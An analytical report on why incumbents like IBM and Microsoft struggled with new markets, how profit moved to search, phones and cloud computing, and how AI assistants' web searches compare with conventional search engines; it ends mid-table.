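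Suppose a firm's old and new businesses share one reputation, scored from 0 (careful and slow) to 10 (quick and experimental). The old business does best at 2 and the new one at 8. Each point away from its ideal lowers the old business's profit by 3 and the smaller new business's profit by 1. If the reputation stays at 2, the new business loses 6. At 8, the old business loses 18, and at 5 the two together lose 12. Senior managers who want the highest total profit will choose 2, so the new business enters its market with a handicap of 6 that an independent entrant doesn't have. The choice may turn out wrong if the new business grows large enough, but managers have to make it while the business is small.

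The two divisions' managers will also fight over the setting. Senior executives would like to pay them for serving the whole firm, but they cannot observe or measure everything that matters, so no pay scheme removes the conflict. Bresnahan and colleagues treat this conflict as a second problem besides the ill-fitting asset, and think it may be the larger one.

Their model has four stages:

1. Search. An outside firm opens a new market.
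2. Institute investment. The incumbent enters with assets that it built for its old market. It makes reasonable forecasts but does not yet know what all its costs will be.
3. Organizational experiment. The incumbent runs the new business and discovers where the two businesses need different things from the shared asset.
4. Assess and resolve. Senior managers settle the conflict, for example by selling the new business or by giving one division control over the other.

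In this account, the trouble comes from one of the firm's greatest strengths, its reputation. A strong reputation is valuable in both markets, so the firm uses it in both, and a mismatch hurts. The divisions wouldn't fight over a weak reputation, because neither would mind losing it.

### IBM's personal computer

IBM dominated computing in large companies. Its field sales force knew the customers well and strongly influenced which products the company made. A group of top executives, the Corporate Management Committee, settled disputes between divisions. This system suited mainframes, the large central machines that ran things like airline reservations, but it worked badly against Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers. IBM's answer, the 4300, was a compromise between the demands of several divisions, and most buyers preferred competing machines.

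IBM had little reason to care about personal computers while they were mainly for hobbyists. In the late 1970s, however, office workers at IBM's own customers began buying them to run programs such as VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet. Bill Lowe, who led a small IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, persuaded the committee to enter the market. The chief executive, Frank Cary, had the group report directly to him and gave it less than a year to produce a machine. He let it be known that any manager who objected would have to travel to headquarters at once, perhaps the next day, to defend the objection, and nobody brought one to the committee for the next year.

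The group worked as an outside entrant would. It bought parts from other companies, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, which had 32 employees when IBM first called. It published technical details so other firms could make software and add-on hardware, and it sold the machine through Sears and Computerland. IBM officially forecast sales of just over 200,000 machines, but the first models eventually sold several million. By 1984 the division had revenue of more than $4 billion and, as a separate company, would have been the third-largest computer maker in the world.

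So far IBM's reputation had helped. Corporate buyers trusted the name, and programmers wrote software for the machine because they expected it to succeed. The one early drawback was that the makers of the leading operating system and word processor were wary of IBM, so the group had to use its second choice for each.

In 1983 IBM's PC division launched the PCjr, a cheaper machine for the home, with a poor keyboard and only partial compatibility with the original PC. Its sales would have been good for a small company, but they publicly embarrassed IBM. A later model had trouble with its hard drives, which came from a single supplier. Mistakes like these are normal in a fast-moving market, but IBM sold mainframes on its reputation for reliability, and the other divisions complained that the PC group was damaging that reputation. The sales force also had a grievance, because Sears was selling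 IBM machines to some of the same customers and the sales force earned no commission on much of that revenue.

Senior management dealt with the complaints by reducing the division's independence. In 1983 it ended the division's direct line to the chief executive. In January 1985 it gave another division control of sales to PC retailers, and that June it moved 200 of the division's top executives from Florida to an office near headquarters.

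From then on the division consulted the rest of IBM before it released anything. Its machines were reliable but expensive and late. Compaq, which made IBM-compatible "clones," sold the first PC with Intel's 80386 processor. IBM tried to regain the lead with a redesigned machine, the PS/2, whose proprietary internal connection, the Micro Channel, did not accept existing expansion cards. IBM's large-systems managers wanted the Micro Channel because it would help PCs reach data on mainframes, but few PC buyers needed that yet. IBM also stopped selling its most popular PC, the PC/AT, in the United States. By 1988 IBM had lost control of the standard it had created, and that year eight makers of compatible machines, including Compaq and Hewlett-Packard, announced their own design, which accepted the old cards.

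Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM could not have entered the PC market in time without outside parts, and that openness attracted the software and hardware that made its PC the standard. They disagree with the popular explanation, which blames IBM for buying its operating system and processor from others. They also rule out cannibalisation as the cause of the conflict, because PCs were not taking sales from mainframes in the mid-1980s, and serious competition for the mainframe business came years later, mostly from other kinds of machine. This makes the case better evidence for diseconomies of scope than any case in which the new product threatens the old one from the start. It doesn't show that an independent division would have kept control, since the clone makers were strong competitors, and Bresnahan and colleagues admit that nobody can say with confidence what would have happened.

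### Microsoft's internet group

When Microsoft's managers rejected the browser in 1994, they were planning to reach the same customers through a proprietary online service, the Microsoft Network (MSN), which would ship with Windows 95. They expected ordinary people to go online in large numbers once fast connections became common, early in the next century, and wanted MSN to be ready by then. Bill Gates doubted that anybody could make much money from open internet software. Microsoft would supply only the "plumbing," the code that connected a Windows PC to the internet, and leave browsers to others.

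Brad Silverberg, a senior manager at Microsoft, organized a small group to study the internet. In April 1995 the group arranged an evening of web browsing for Bill Gates, who kept going for much of the night. Gates wrote his "Internet Tidal Wave" memo a month later. Ben Slivka, a member of the group, wrote a companion paper called "The Web is the Next Platform."

Like IBM, Microsoft then set up a separate division, the Internet Platform and Tools Division, outside the Windows group. It grew to about 4,500 people and released new versions of the browser quickly, adding features in response to Netscape's. Gates and his closest advisers intervened more often than IBM's executives had, but for a while they usually sided with the browser team.

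Microsoft's browser group came into conflict with the rest of the company almost at once. The Windows group wanted Internet Explorer to run only on Windows 95, to give people a reason to upgrade. The browser group needed it to run on older versions of Windows and on the Macintosh, because Netscape already did. To get America Online to adopt Internet Explorer, Microsoft gave up MSN's special place on the Windows desktop, which top management had long promised to protect, and many MSN employees left over the following year. The worst dispute was about applications that ran inside the browser. Internet Explorer had to support them to compete with Netscape, but they were the reason Navigator had become a threat to Windows.

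Once Microsoft was clearly winning the browser contest, its senior managers could keep the Windows and internet businesses separate, rebuild the company around the internet, or return to the strategy they had followed before the contest. They chose the last. Not long after the release of Internet Explorer 3, they dissolved the internet division and gave the browser to the Windows group. The effort to make the browser work with other companies' systems lost momentum, and Silverberg and Slivka eventually left.

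Bresnahan and colleagues don't call this a mistake, because it protected Windows and Office, "the two largest profit streams ever created." But they think Microsoft gave up real opportunities in online business, and that running both businesses would have been very profitable if the conflicts between them had been less costly.

The incentive account explains much of the same history. Microsoft did little while Netscape looked unimportant, spent heavily when it looked dangerous, and lost interest once the danger had passed. In the worked example above, its stake rose from near 20 toward 90 and then fell back. Keeping the internet division independent would also have risked cannibalising Windows profits. But the incentive account doesn't explain why Microsoft could not easily keep both strategies going in separate divisions. The difficulty was that the browser and Windows reached the same users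 and developers under the same name. IBM could at least have sold its PC division, but Microsoft could not sell its browser during the contest because it needed the browser to protect Windows.

### Rational choice or habit?

Dosi (2012), in his *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"*, admired the two histories but disagreed with the explanation. He thinks a firm's capabilities, its routines and its managers' shared picture of the business matter more than incentives. These habits change slowly and can survive a change of leadership. In his view, IBM had every ability it needed for personal computers, but its established way of working prevailed over the new one. Presenting the result as a rational response to costs reminds him of Dr. Pangloss, who insists in Voltaire's *Candide* that every disaster is for the best.

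The objection is reasonable, since almost any decision looks rational once somebody has listed enough hidden costs. But Bresnahan and colleagues are more cautious than Dosi suggests. They say they can't tell from the record whether IBM's executives calculated carefully or simply lost an internal political fight, and they claim only that the conflict forced some kind of compromise. Dosi also thinks IBM probably had an alternative, an "IBM Holding" that owned both businesses without coordinating them. He doubts the company could have accepted it, because it went against everything IBM's managers believed about how to run the firm. The two businesses would also still have shared a name, so the arrangement might have ended the meetings but not the complaints about reliability.

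Both sides have to account for firms that did renew themselves. In 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a family of compatible computers, over the objections of every manager in charge of an existing computer line. System/360 brought in more revenue than any other computer product line for over two decades. IBM later became a leader in computer services, and Microsoft moved successfully from programming tools into applications and, much later, into games. The American Marketing Association's *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* (2021) notes that Toyota released the first mass-produced hybrid car in 1997, though it left the big bet on fully electric cars to the newcomer Tesla.

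Bresnahan and colleagues suggest that IBM and Microsoft succeeded in these other markets because the old and new businesses needed the same things from the assets they shared. This is plausible for System/360, which IBM sold to the same customers through the same sales force. System/360 was also meant to replace IBM's existing machines, which counts against the idea that cannibalisation alone stops incumbents. But the shared-assets explanation is too easy to apply in hindsight, and Bresnahan and colleagues offer no general theory of which assets a firm must share. To make a prediction, an observer has to name the asset in advance and say how the two businesses would use it differently.

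### What to look for

All three accounts predict that an incumbent will be slow at first, so a late start doesn't favor any one of them. They differ about what happens afterwards.

| Account | Signs that fit | Signs against |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Little effort while the rival looks weak, heavy spending once it looks strong, and less again if it fades | Continued delay after managers accept that a rival will take the sales anyway |
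| Disruption | The best customers reject the new product, while people the incumbent doesn't serve buy it and it improves quickly | The incumbent's best customers are among the first to adopt it |
| Diseconomies of scope | A separate unit does well, then disputes grow over reputation, sales channels or partners, and the old business takes control | Both businesses want the same things from the shared asset, or the unit stays independent for years without serious conflict |

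By these signs, disruption theory fits IBM's early indifference to the personal computer, when it was a hobbyists' machine, but fits the browser case poorly, because Windows users were eager to have a browser. The incentive account best fits Microsoft's timing. Diseconomies of scope best explain what happened inside IBM after its PC succeeded.

Outsiders can seldom watch a company's internal disputes as they happen. They learned of Microsoft's only because the antitrust case made its emails public. They can more easily see whom the head of a new unit reports to, whether the people who built it are leaving, and whether the new product now comes with conditions that mainly help the old one. These signs can appear well before market share changes. IBM's PC division lost its direct line to the chief executive in 1983, while its sales were still growing fast and about three years before clone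 makers began to take the technical lead.

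## How profit moved to other layers while the old market survived

Microsoft continued to dominate the market for PC operating systems after 2001, and Windows kept earning it billions of dollars a year. But most of the large new profits in computing came from search advertising, smartphones, app stores and cloud computing. Microsoft later made large profits from its own cloud business, which depends only loosely on Windows.

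### Why profit collects at one layer

Suppose buyers value a complete computer system at 1,000. Many firms compete to make the parts, assemble them and sell the result, and together those layers cost 600, including an ordinary return for investors. A single firm owns the operating system, which costs almost nothing to copy and has no good substitute. An assembler that adds 50 to its price loses its customers to other assemblers, so the competitive layers bring in only 600. The owner of the operating system can charge almost 400 before buyers give up on the whole system. If the parts makers then cut their costs by 100, competition forces their prices down by 100, and the operating system's owner can charge almost 500, even though it did nothing to produce the saving.

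At the original costs, a new browser might run the same applications on a rival operating system that anyone can install for free. If buyers value a system with the rival software at 950, the owner of the old operating system can charge no more than 50. The other 350 goes to whoever is now hard to replace. A firm that owned the only good browser could take most of it, but if several firms gave away good browsers, buyers would keep it through a lower price.

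The owner of the old system may still have a good business. Suppose browsers are free, but 60 of every 100 buyers also need an older program that runs only on the owner's system. The owner can charge 50 and sell to all 100, earning 5,000, or keep charging 400 and sell only to those 60, earning 24,000, so it keeps the price at 400. Its profit falls from the 40,000 it earned when all 100 bought at that price, but its remaining customers notice no change. If the market then doubles and none of the new buyers need the old program, the owner's share of sales falls from 60% to 30%, while its profit stays at 24,000.

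The idea that profit follows scarcity, and often misses the inventor, owes much to the economist David Teece. His *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, describes the British company EMI, which introduced the CAT scanner in the United States in 1973. EMI lost market leadership within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while later entrants went on profiting. Teece explains this by how easily others can copy an invention and by who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution and repair services. These assets matter little while several designs compete. Once one design wins and competition turns to price, an inventor with weak patents needs them badly, and their owners can bargain for much of the profit. Owners have this power only if their assets are specialized. A running-shoe plant can make almost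 any company's shoes, so an inventor doesn't have to pay much to use one.

*Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) applies the same reasoning to whole chains of products. Teece calls an asset a bottleneck if many people want it and it has no competitive supply, and he predicts that the owners of bottlenecks earn most of the profit. In PCs, the bottlenecks were Windows and Intel's processors.

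*The Innovator's Solution* (2003), by Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor, proposes an explanation for why the bottleneck moves, which it calls the law of conservation of attractive profits. While a product is not yet good enough, the firm that designs its parts together earns the money, because improving performance means adjusting each part to the others. Once the product does more than most customers need, makers can settle on standard connections and let rival firms supply each part. Profit then disappears at that stage and appears at a neighboring one that is still not good enough. *Modularization vs. Integration*, a post on Microsoft's site for programmers, calls this the book's most important theory. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, uses IBM as its example. IBM held 70% of the mainframe market and 95% of that market's profits when it turned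 to Microsoft for its PC's operating system and Intel for the processor, and those two suppliers later took most of the computer industry's profits.

"Law" is too strong a word. In the invented example, the 350 could go to one browser maker or leave the industry, depending on how many good browsers there were. The theory also assumes that firms improve products past what customers need, but the experts who checked Christensen's earlier theory seldom saw this happen.

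A firm can also try to steer the profit toward itself. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, advised firms to commoditize their complements, which means turning them into goods that many sellers offer in the same form for little more than they cost to make. The cheaper a product's complements are, the more people will pay for the product. The essayist Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks Spolsky probably took the idea from *Information Rules* (1999), by Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. Varian later worked as an economist at Google.

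Spolsky's main example is Microsoft's license to IBM, which left Microsoft free to sell the same operating system to other companies. Hundreds of firms cloned the PC, prices fell, and every clone needed Microsoft's software. He thought software makers could turn hardware into a commodity far more easily than hardware makers could do the same to software. A small amount of code lets one disk drive replace another, but people notice small differences between word processors. He thought Sun, which sold computers, had made a mistake with Java, because the language made operating systems interchangeable and Sun's own machines along with them.

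To protect Windows, Microsoft turned the browser into a commodity by giving away Internet Explorer. But free browsers raised demand for everything people use with a browser, including websites and search engines that Microsoft did not own.

*Kingpins, Bottlenecks, and Value Dynamics Along a Sector* (Jacobides and Tae, 2015) tracks how value shifted between layers of the U.S. computer industry by measuring each segment's share of the industry's total stock market value, for example that of computer assemblers against that of software and microprocessor makers. This method reveals shifts that no single company's accounts would show, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

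### Internet Explorer after its victory

Bresnahan (2004), in *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry*, counted three successive dominant firms in spreadsheets and three in word processors, but found that new firms had stopped displacing the leaders in the most strategic PC markets about ten years earlier. New firms had kept getting opportunities to do so, and computer chips were improving faster than before, so he looked for the reason in how the markets worked. He also noted that the spreadsheet and the word processor, which made the PC valuable, came from outsiders, while many early PC inventors detested the thought of their machine as an office tool. Similarly, the browser's most profitable uses came from firms that had no part in the fight between Microsoft and Netscape.

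Microsoft had meanwhile lost interest in the browser. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified in 2023 that the browser market had "kind of stagnated" before Google entered and that Microsoft had little incentive to improve its product, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He was defending Google in an antitrust trial, but his account fits Microsoft's decision to dissolve its internet division once it was beating Netscape.

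Netscape had published its browser's code before it disappeared. The Mozilla project took over the code and released Firefox in 2004. Google released Chrome in 2008 and could advertise it on its own home page, one of the most visited on the web. *Browser War* (Avaux, Georgin and colleagues, 2013), an article by business students, dates Internet Explorer's decline from 2003 and puts its share at 12.1% by the autumn of 2013. It gives no source for that figure, and other counts from the time were much higher. StatCounter, a firm that measures traffic on a large sample of websites, found that Chrome passed Internet Explorer worldwide in May 2012. Microsoft rebuilt its newer browser, Edge, on Chrome's open-source code in 2020 and retired Internet Explorer in 2022.

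Internet Explorer came with every Windows PC throughout its decline. Preinstallation had been enough to beat a rival of similar quality in 1998, when most people knew little about browsers, but ten years later it could not keep users on a neglected browser when another powerful firm was promoting a better one.

The software Bill Gates had worried about in 1995 took more than a decade to arrive, and it came in another company's browser. By then people read their mail and edited documents in the browser, and Google Docs worked the same on a Macintosh as on a Windows PC. Pichai, then in charge of Chrome, called it "the underlying layer on which all our cloud operations run," as Avaux and colleagues report. Windows survived because so many businesses, like the 60 buyers in the example, still depended on programs written for it.

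Most of the profit from the web itself went to search, one layer beyond the browser. Browsers were free, and someone with a question could often substitute one newspaper or shop for another. Places near the top of the search results were scarce, so advertisers bid against each other for them. Google's revenue, nearly all from advertising, grew from $86 million in 2001 to $29 billion in 2010. Teece points out that Google held this position without any lock-in. Yahoo, an early leader with just as little hold on its users, had lost them to Google, so Google had a strong reason to worry about which firms controlled the layers between users and its search box.

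### Why Google built Chrome and Android

A browser's maker could choose which search engine the browser used. In 2005 Google complained about how Microsoft's new Internet Explorer 7 would handle search, according to Search Engine Land's *Google CEO details how Chrome helped grow Google Search*. In a 2007 document that the U.S. Department of Justice showed at the search trial, Google called the default home page a "powerful strategic weapon" in search and an easy way to defend its share.

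Chrome put Google's search engine inside Google's own browser. Pichai testified that the company expected the simpler design to increase searching, and a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News describes a 2010 internal email that supported this. Users who switched to Chrome from Internet Explorer made 48% more Google searches, and those who switched from Firefox made 27% more. These figures overstate Chrome's effect if the people who installed a new browser were also those whose web use was growing. The smaller gain among Firefox users is less open to this doubt, because they had already changed browsers once.

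Phones posed the same problem on a larger scale. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €4.34 billion for illegal practices regarding Android mobile devices* (2018), Google understood early that the move from desktop PCs to mobile internet would fundamentally change its search business. It bought the developer of the Android operating system in 2005 to keep people using Google Search on their phones.

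Google's public explanation was more colorful. At a developers' conference in 2010, Google executive Vic Gundotra said Android's creator, Andy Rubin, had told him that without Google the world faced a "draconian future" with a choice of only one man, one phone and one carrier, Fortune (2010) reported. The man was Apple's Steve Jobs. eWeek's version of the quote also includes one company. This cannot be why Google bought Android, because the purchase came two years before the first iPhone. But both explanations describe the same fear, that one firm would control everybody's phone and decide what ran on it.

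Google gave away Android's source code, so any manufacturer could build a phone on it, but Google kept control of the Google Play store. The store accounted for more than 90% of apps downloaded on Android devices, and manufacturers told the European Commission that they could not sell phones without it. To get it, they had to install Google Search and Chrome and promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. The Commission found evidence that this promise had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's version.

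The Commission also found that in 2016, more than 95% of search queries on Android phones, which had Google's apps preinstalled, went to Google. On Windows Mobile phones, which came with Microsoft's search engine, Bing, less than 25% did. People who bought a Windows phone in 2016 may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, so preinstallation may not explain the whole gap. The gap still gives an idea of how much Google might have lost if Microsoft had won the phone market.

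Losing a customer to Apple cost Google much less. Google paid Apple to make Google Search the default on Apple's phones, so most Apple users went on searching with Google. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia declined to make Google sell Chrome, or to include a sale of Android as a possible later step.

### Who earned the money from phones

Phones brought new operating systems, and with them new bottlenecks. Apple opened its App Store within a year of the iPhone's launch and earned most of its profit by selling the devices, which no other company could make. Google earned its money from advertising on phones that other firms built. Teece observes that the makers of Android phones competed their own profits away. The mobile networks did badly too. AT&T was the only US network with the iPhone until 2011, when Apple released a version for its rival Verizon to reach more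 customers. No company took Intel's place in phone processors, because the British firm ARM licensed its designs to many competing chipmakers and kept its royalties low.

Teece reproduces figures on this from an investors' publication. They are Q ratios, which divide a company's market value by the cost of replacing its assets. A high ratio means that investors expect profits well above normal.

| Company | Main layer | 2008 | Second quarter of 2009 |
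|---|---|---|---|
| Research in Motion (BlackBerry) | Phones with its own operating system | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Qualcomm | Communications chips | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Apple | Phones with its own operating system | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Nokia | Phones, mostly with its own operating system | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Motorola | Phones | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sprint | Mobile network | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| S&P 500 average | | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Investors were right that networks were a poor investment. But the company they rated highest, Research in Motion, lost nearly all its customers over the next few years and stopped making its own phones in 2016.

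The app stores became valuable in their own right. Apple's services, mostly app sales, brought in $5.99 billion in the first quarter of 2016, nearly 12% of its revenue. Regulators have since targeted this layer. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €430 million for restricting how businesses on Google Play could direct customers to other, often cheaper, places to buy (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

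### Windows and Microsoft over the same years

According to StatCounter, Windows accounted for about 95% of web use on desktop and laptop computers in early 2009 and about 70% in 2025, so it lost share slowly on PCs and is still far ahead. When phones are included, Android passed Windows in 2017, and Windows accounted for only about a quarter of web use in 2025. Most of that change came from people using phones, often in addition to a PC.

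Microsoft's annual reports show revenue of $25 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2001, $62 billion in 2010 and $282 billion in 2025. That last year, Windows and devices brought in about $17 billion, or 6% of the total, while server software and cloud services brought in $98 billion. Azure, which rents out computing power and storage in Microsoft's data centers, brought in more than $75 billion by itself.

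Azure runs the free Linux system as well as Windows, so its success does not depend on which operating system customers have on their own computers. It did benefit from the long relationships with business customers that Microsoft had built through Windows and Office. The old and new businesses needed roughly the same thing from those relationships. Microsoft also stopped using its other products to support Windows. In 2014, soon after Satya Nadella became chief executive, it released Office for Apple's iPad.

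That same spring Microsoft stopped charging the makers of phones and small tablets for Windows. They could use Android for free, so they had no reason to pay. PC makers went on paying for much the same product because their customers still needed Windows programs.

Windows kept most of its PC users, but the browser and then the phone replaced it as the platform developers write for first. Windows is still profitable, but it is now a small part of Microsoft's business and a smaller part of the industry's. Investors felt the effects for years, and Microsoft's share price did not pass its December 1999 peak until 2016, although its revenue had more than tripled by then.

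### Nokia, where the product line collapsed

The Finnish company Nokia led the phone market for much longer than Netscape had led the browser market, though with a smaller share. Teece notes that five firms held 70% to 80% of the world market in the early 2000s and that Nokia alone sold a third or more of all mobile phones as late as 2010. Its smartphones ran Symbian, an operating system it had taken over. The research firm Gartner estimated that Symbian ran on about 38% of the smartphones sold in 2010 and about 1% of those sold in the last quarter of 2012.

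In early 2011 Stephen Elop, Nokia's new chief executive, told employees that competitors were "taking our market share with an entire ecosystem," meaning the apps and services around the phone. Nokia then announced that it would move its smartphones to Microsoft's Windows Phone. Buyers learned that Symbian had no future months before any replacement was on sale, which probably hastened its fall. Microsoft bought the phone business in 2014 and wrote off $7.6 billion on it a year later. Nokia survived as a maker of network equipment.

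This case differs from that of Windows in several ways. The browser complemented the Windows PC, while hardly anyone carries two phones, so each iPhone sold could replace the sale of a Nokia phone. Symbian also had a much weaker applications barrier. Few owners had bought programs they would miss, and they could keep their phone numbers when they switched. Most people in 2010 had not yet bought a smartphone, so the market was still open to whichever system could attract the most developers.

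Phones also wear out quickly, so Nokia had very little time to correct a mistake. If owners replace their phones every two years and half of them choose the same brand again, a company has kept a quarter of its customers after four years. If PC owners buy every five years and 90% stay with Windows, Microsoft loses a tenth of its customers in five years.

Google Search today partly resembles each of these cases. People can use an AI assistant without giving up search, just as they added browsers to Windows. But they can leave search more easily than Nokia's customers could switch phones, since those customers usually kept a phone until it wore out.

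### Precedents chosen for survival

The survival of Windows makes it both a tempting precedent and a biased one. If ten leading products each faced a new interface and three survived, somebody looking for lessons among today's household names would find only those three and conclude that leaders usually adapt. A writer who collects famous collapses makes the opposite error. Christensen's hand-picked examples raised the same worry about selection.

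A fairer method is to choose cases by the threat they faced, before looking at how they ended. The PC industry allows a crude version of this. In 1980, word processors, spreadsheets, operating systems and the computers themselves each had a clear leader. Bresnahan found that all four leaders lost their position within a few years of IBM's entry in 1981, including CP/M, an operating system that already benefited from network effects. A similar list from 1995 would include Windows and Microsoft Office, which both still lead on PCs, so the same industry supports opposite conclusions depending on the starting date. The most likely reason is that in 1980 most of the people who would ever buy a PC for office work had not yet done so, and a newcomer could win them without persuading anyone to switch.

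Microsoft's growth in cloud services should be interpreted with the same caution, because the company also tried phones and portable music players in the same years, with the same money, and failed in both markets.

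## What an assistant does with a question, and which searches it can replace

Suppose a traveler wants to know whether she can take a folding bicycle on the train from Paris to Milan. Two railway companies serve the route, each with its own baggage rules. A search engine and an AI assistant will probably both find the right pages, but she usually won't read them herself if she uses the assistant.

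### How a search engine handles the question

A search engine does most of its work before anyone asks a question. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and copy the pages they reach. The engine uses these copies to build an inverted index, which lists the pages that contain each word and records how often and where the word appears on each page. When the traveler types "folding bike train Paris Milan," the engine finds matching pages in the index and ranks them. Rare words count for more than common ones, so "folding" affects the ranking more than "train." Google's PageRank formula also treats a link as a vote for the page it points to, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves.

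The traveler then sees about ten links and some advertisements. She opens one page to find the first company's rules, goes back, opens another for the second company's, and works out the answer.

### How an assistant handles it

The assistant's language model either answers from its training or writes a search request. If it writes a request, ordinary software runs the search and adds the text it finds to the model's input. The model can then request another search or answer.

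Amani, Lee and colleagues observed these steps in real use for *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026). They recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested their own chat histories under European privacy law and donated them. The 171,264 conversations include the assistants' searches as well as their answers.

Nearly 80% of the users' messages were longer than 20 words, but almost all the queries the assistants wrote from them had fewer than 10 to 15 words. People's own search queries typically have two to four. Most of the words in an assistant's opening query came from earlier in the conversation, so the traveler would not have to repeat that her bicycle folds. Later queries added specific dates, places and names.

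When ChatGPT searched, it sent about three queries per message, often several at once, and collected 43 links on average. Claude sent its queries one at a time, averaging fewer than two per message, and collected 17 links on average. ChatGPT cited only about four links in its answer, so its users saw about a tenth of the links it had collected.

### Three kinds of search

In *A taxonomy of web search*, Broder divided searches by what the user wants. He had worked at AltaVista, an early search engine, and estimated how common each kind was from a 2001 survey of its users and a sample of its query log.

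| Class of query | What the user wants | Example | Survey | Query log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigational | To reach a site she has in mind | Greyhound Bus | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | To learn something from one or more pages | Scoville heat units | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | To do something on a site, such as shop or download a file | Buying a ticket | about 36% | 30% |

These shares are rough. Only about one user in ten answered the survey, and Broder classified 400 logged queries himself. He warned that inferring intent from a query is "usually a wild guess." The mix has surely changed since 2001, when many people searched for files to download. Still, if an assistant had answered every informational query perfectly, more than half of AltaVista's searches would have remained.

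The bicycle question is informational, and an assistant can answer it fully. A cautious traveler may check the railway's own page, but she does not have to.

Her next request might be "Buy me a ticket for Friday morning," which is transactional. The assistant can compare times and prices, and some assistants can fill in the booking form, but the railway must still sell her the seat. The results page is easier to replace than the railway because it only directed her to the railway's site. Broder thought transactional queries were "probably the easiest to monetize," so Google has more to lose here than on the bicycle question.

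She might also write: "I reach Milan at nine on Friday with a folding bike and a tired six-year-old. My sister in Bergamo goes to bed early. Should we stay in Milan that night, and can you write her a message that won't hurt her feelings?" Nobody would have typed this into a search engine, because no page contains the answer, so Google has not lost a search. The assistant may still search for late trains or hotel prices before it replies.

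Navigational queries give an assistant little to do, since a user who wants the railway's home page is one click away from it already.

The number of messages sent to an assistant is therefore a poor measure of lost searches. OpenAI tries to allow for this when it compares ChatGPT with Google. It counts only messages that lead ChatGPT to search the web, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI заявила про стрімке зростання пошуку через ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. But this count omits requests to explain a term, which people used to type into Google, and it would include the message about the sister if ChatGPT looked up a train. Usage data are needed to find out whether people search less.

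### How often assistants search, and when it helps

In the donated histories, ChatGPT searched the web in 6.1% of its replies, Grok in 5.6%, DeepSeek in 4.8% and Claude in 2.6%. These averages understate how often the assistants search now, because the share has risen steadily and the histories go back to a time when the assistants seldom searched or could not. Questions about travel, weather, shopping and events led to the most searches, while questions about programming, mathematics and language led to some of the fewest.

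Users of different assistants ask different things, so Amani and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They took the opening messages of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally led to a search, and sent them to one model from each company. Another AI model then graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the grades for factual accuracy.

| Model | Searched, out of 1,000 | Grade with search | Same questions, search switched off | Questions it chose not to search |
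|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Part of the difference in search rates comes from the instructions companies give their models. When Amani and colleagues swapped instructions between OpenAI models, the choice of model affected search rates more than the instructions did. The o4-mini model searched on 634 messages under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 under its own instructions and 169 under o4-mini's.

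Searching improved the accuracy grades of three models by half a point or more. With search, Claude's answers became slightly more complete but slightly less accurate and less relevant. Claude searched the most, which suggests that it searched needlessly, but Grok searched nearly as often and its grades improved, so the quality of the results, or what the model did with them, must matter too.

The grades are shaky. An OpenAI model assigned them, and when three people rated the accuracy of 30 answers as a check, their ratings agreed hardly better than chance by one standard measure. Claude's loss of 0.12 is too small to mean much on this scale, but the larger gains are more believable.

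Every model did best on the questions it answered without searching the web. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they can do without a search. But those questions may have been easier, and the study did not test the models on the same questions with search required.

### Different sources from the same web

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to Google, Bing and six AI services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. The queries were mostly trending keywords and related questions that Google suggested for them.

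The AI services linked to 4.3 pages per answer on average, compared with 10.3 on a conventional results page. Grok gave no links in 82% of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38%. Of the websites in the data, 38% appeared in both kinds of service, 37% only in the AI services, and the remaining quarter only in Google or Bing. When an AI service and a conventional engine linked to the same site, it was most often the one the conventional engine ranked first.

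The unfamiliar sources were not clearly better or worse. Most of the AI services cited less popular sites than Google did, but ChatGPT's were about as popular. The AI services did no better than the conventional engines on ratings of credibility and political balance, and about as many of their links led to malicious sites.

Google's own summaries also often cite different sources from those its search ranks highest. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that about 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) found that, on health questions, AI Overviews cited only 44% of Google's top five results. Xu and colleagues judged the cited sites more credible than the rest of the first page, while Agnoli and colleagues judged them less credible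 on four of six criteria. Both could be right, because Xu and colleagues used reputation scores for whole websites across many topics, while Agnoli and colleagues checked health pages for details such as a named author and a date.

An assistant can cite different sources from a conventional search while using the same index. It may split the traveler's question into one query for each railway, and a page that ranks thirtieth for her original wording may rank first for one of those queries. Both studies looked only at the top of the conventional results, so many of the "new" sites were probably already in Google's index.

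### How often the answers are right

Accuracy affects how many searches an assistant can replace, because a user who has to check an answer needs the websites again. Three tests in 2026 measured the accuracy of AI Overviews, which reach more people than any separate assistant.

| Test | Questions | Correctness | Support from the cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|
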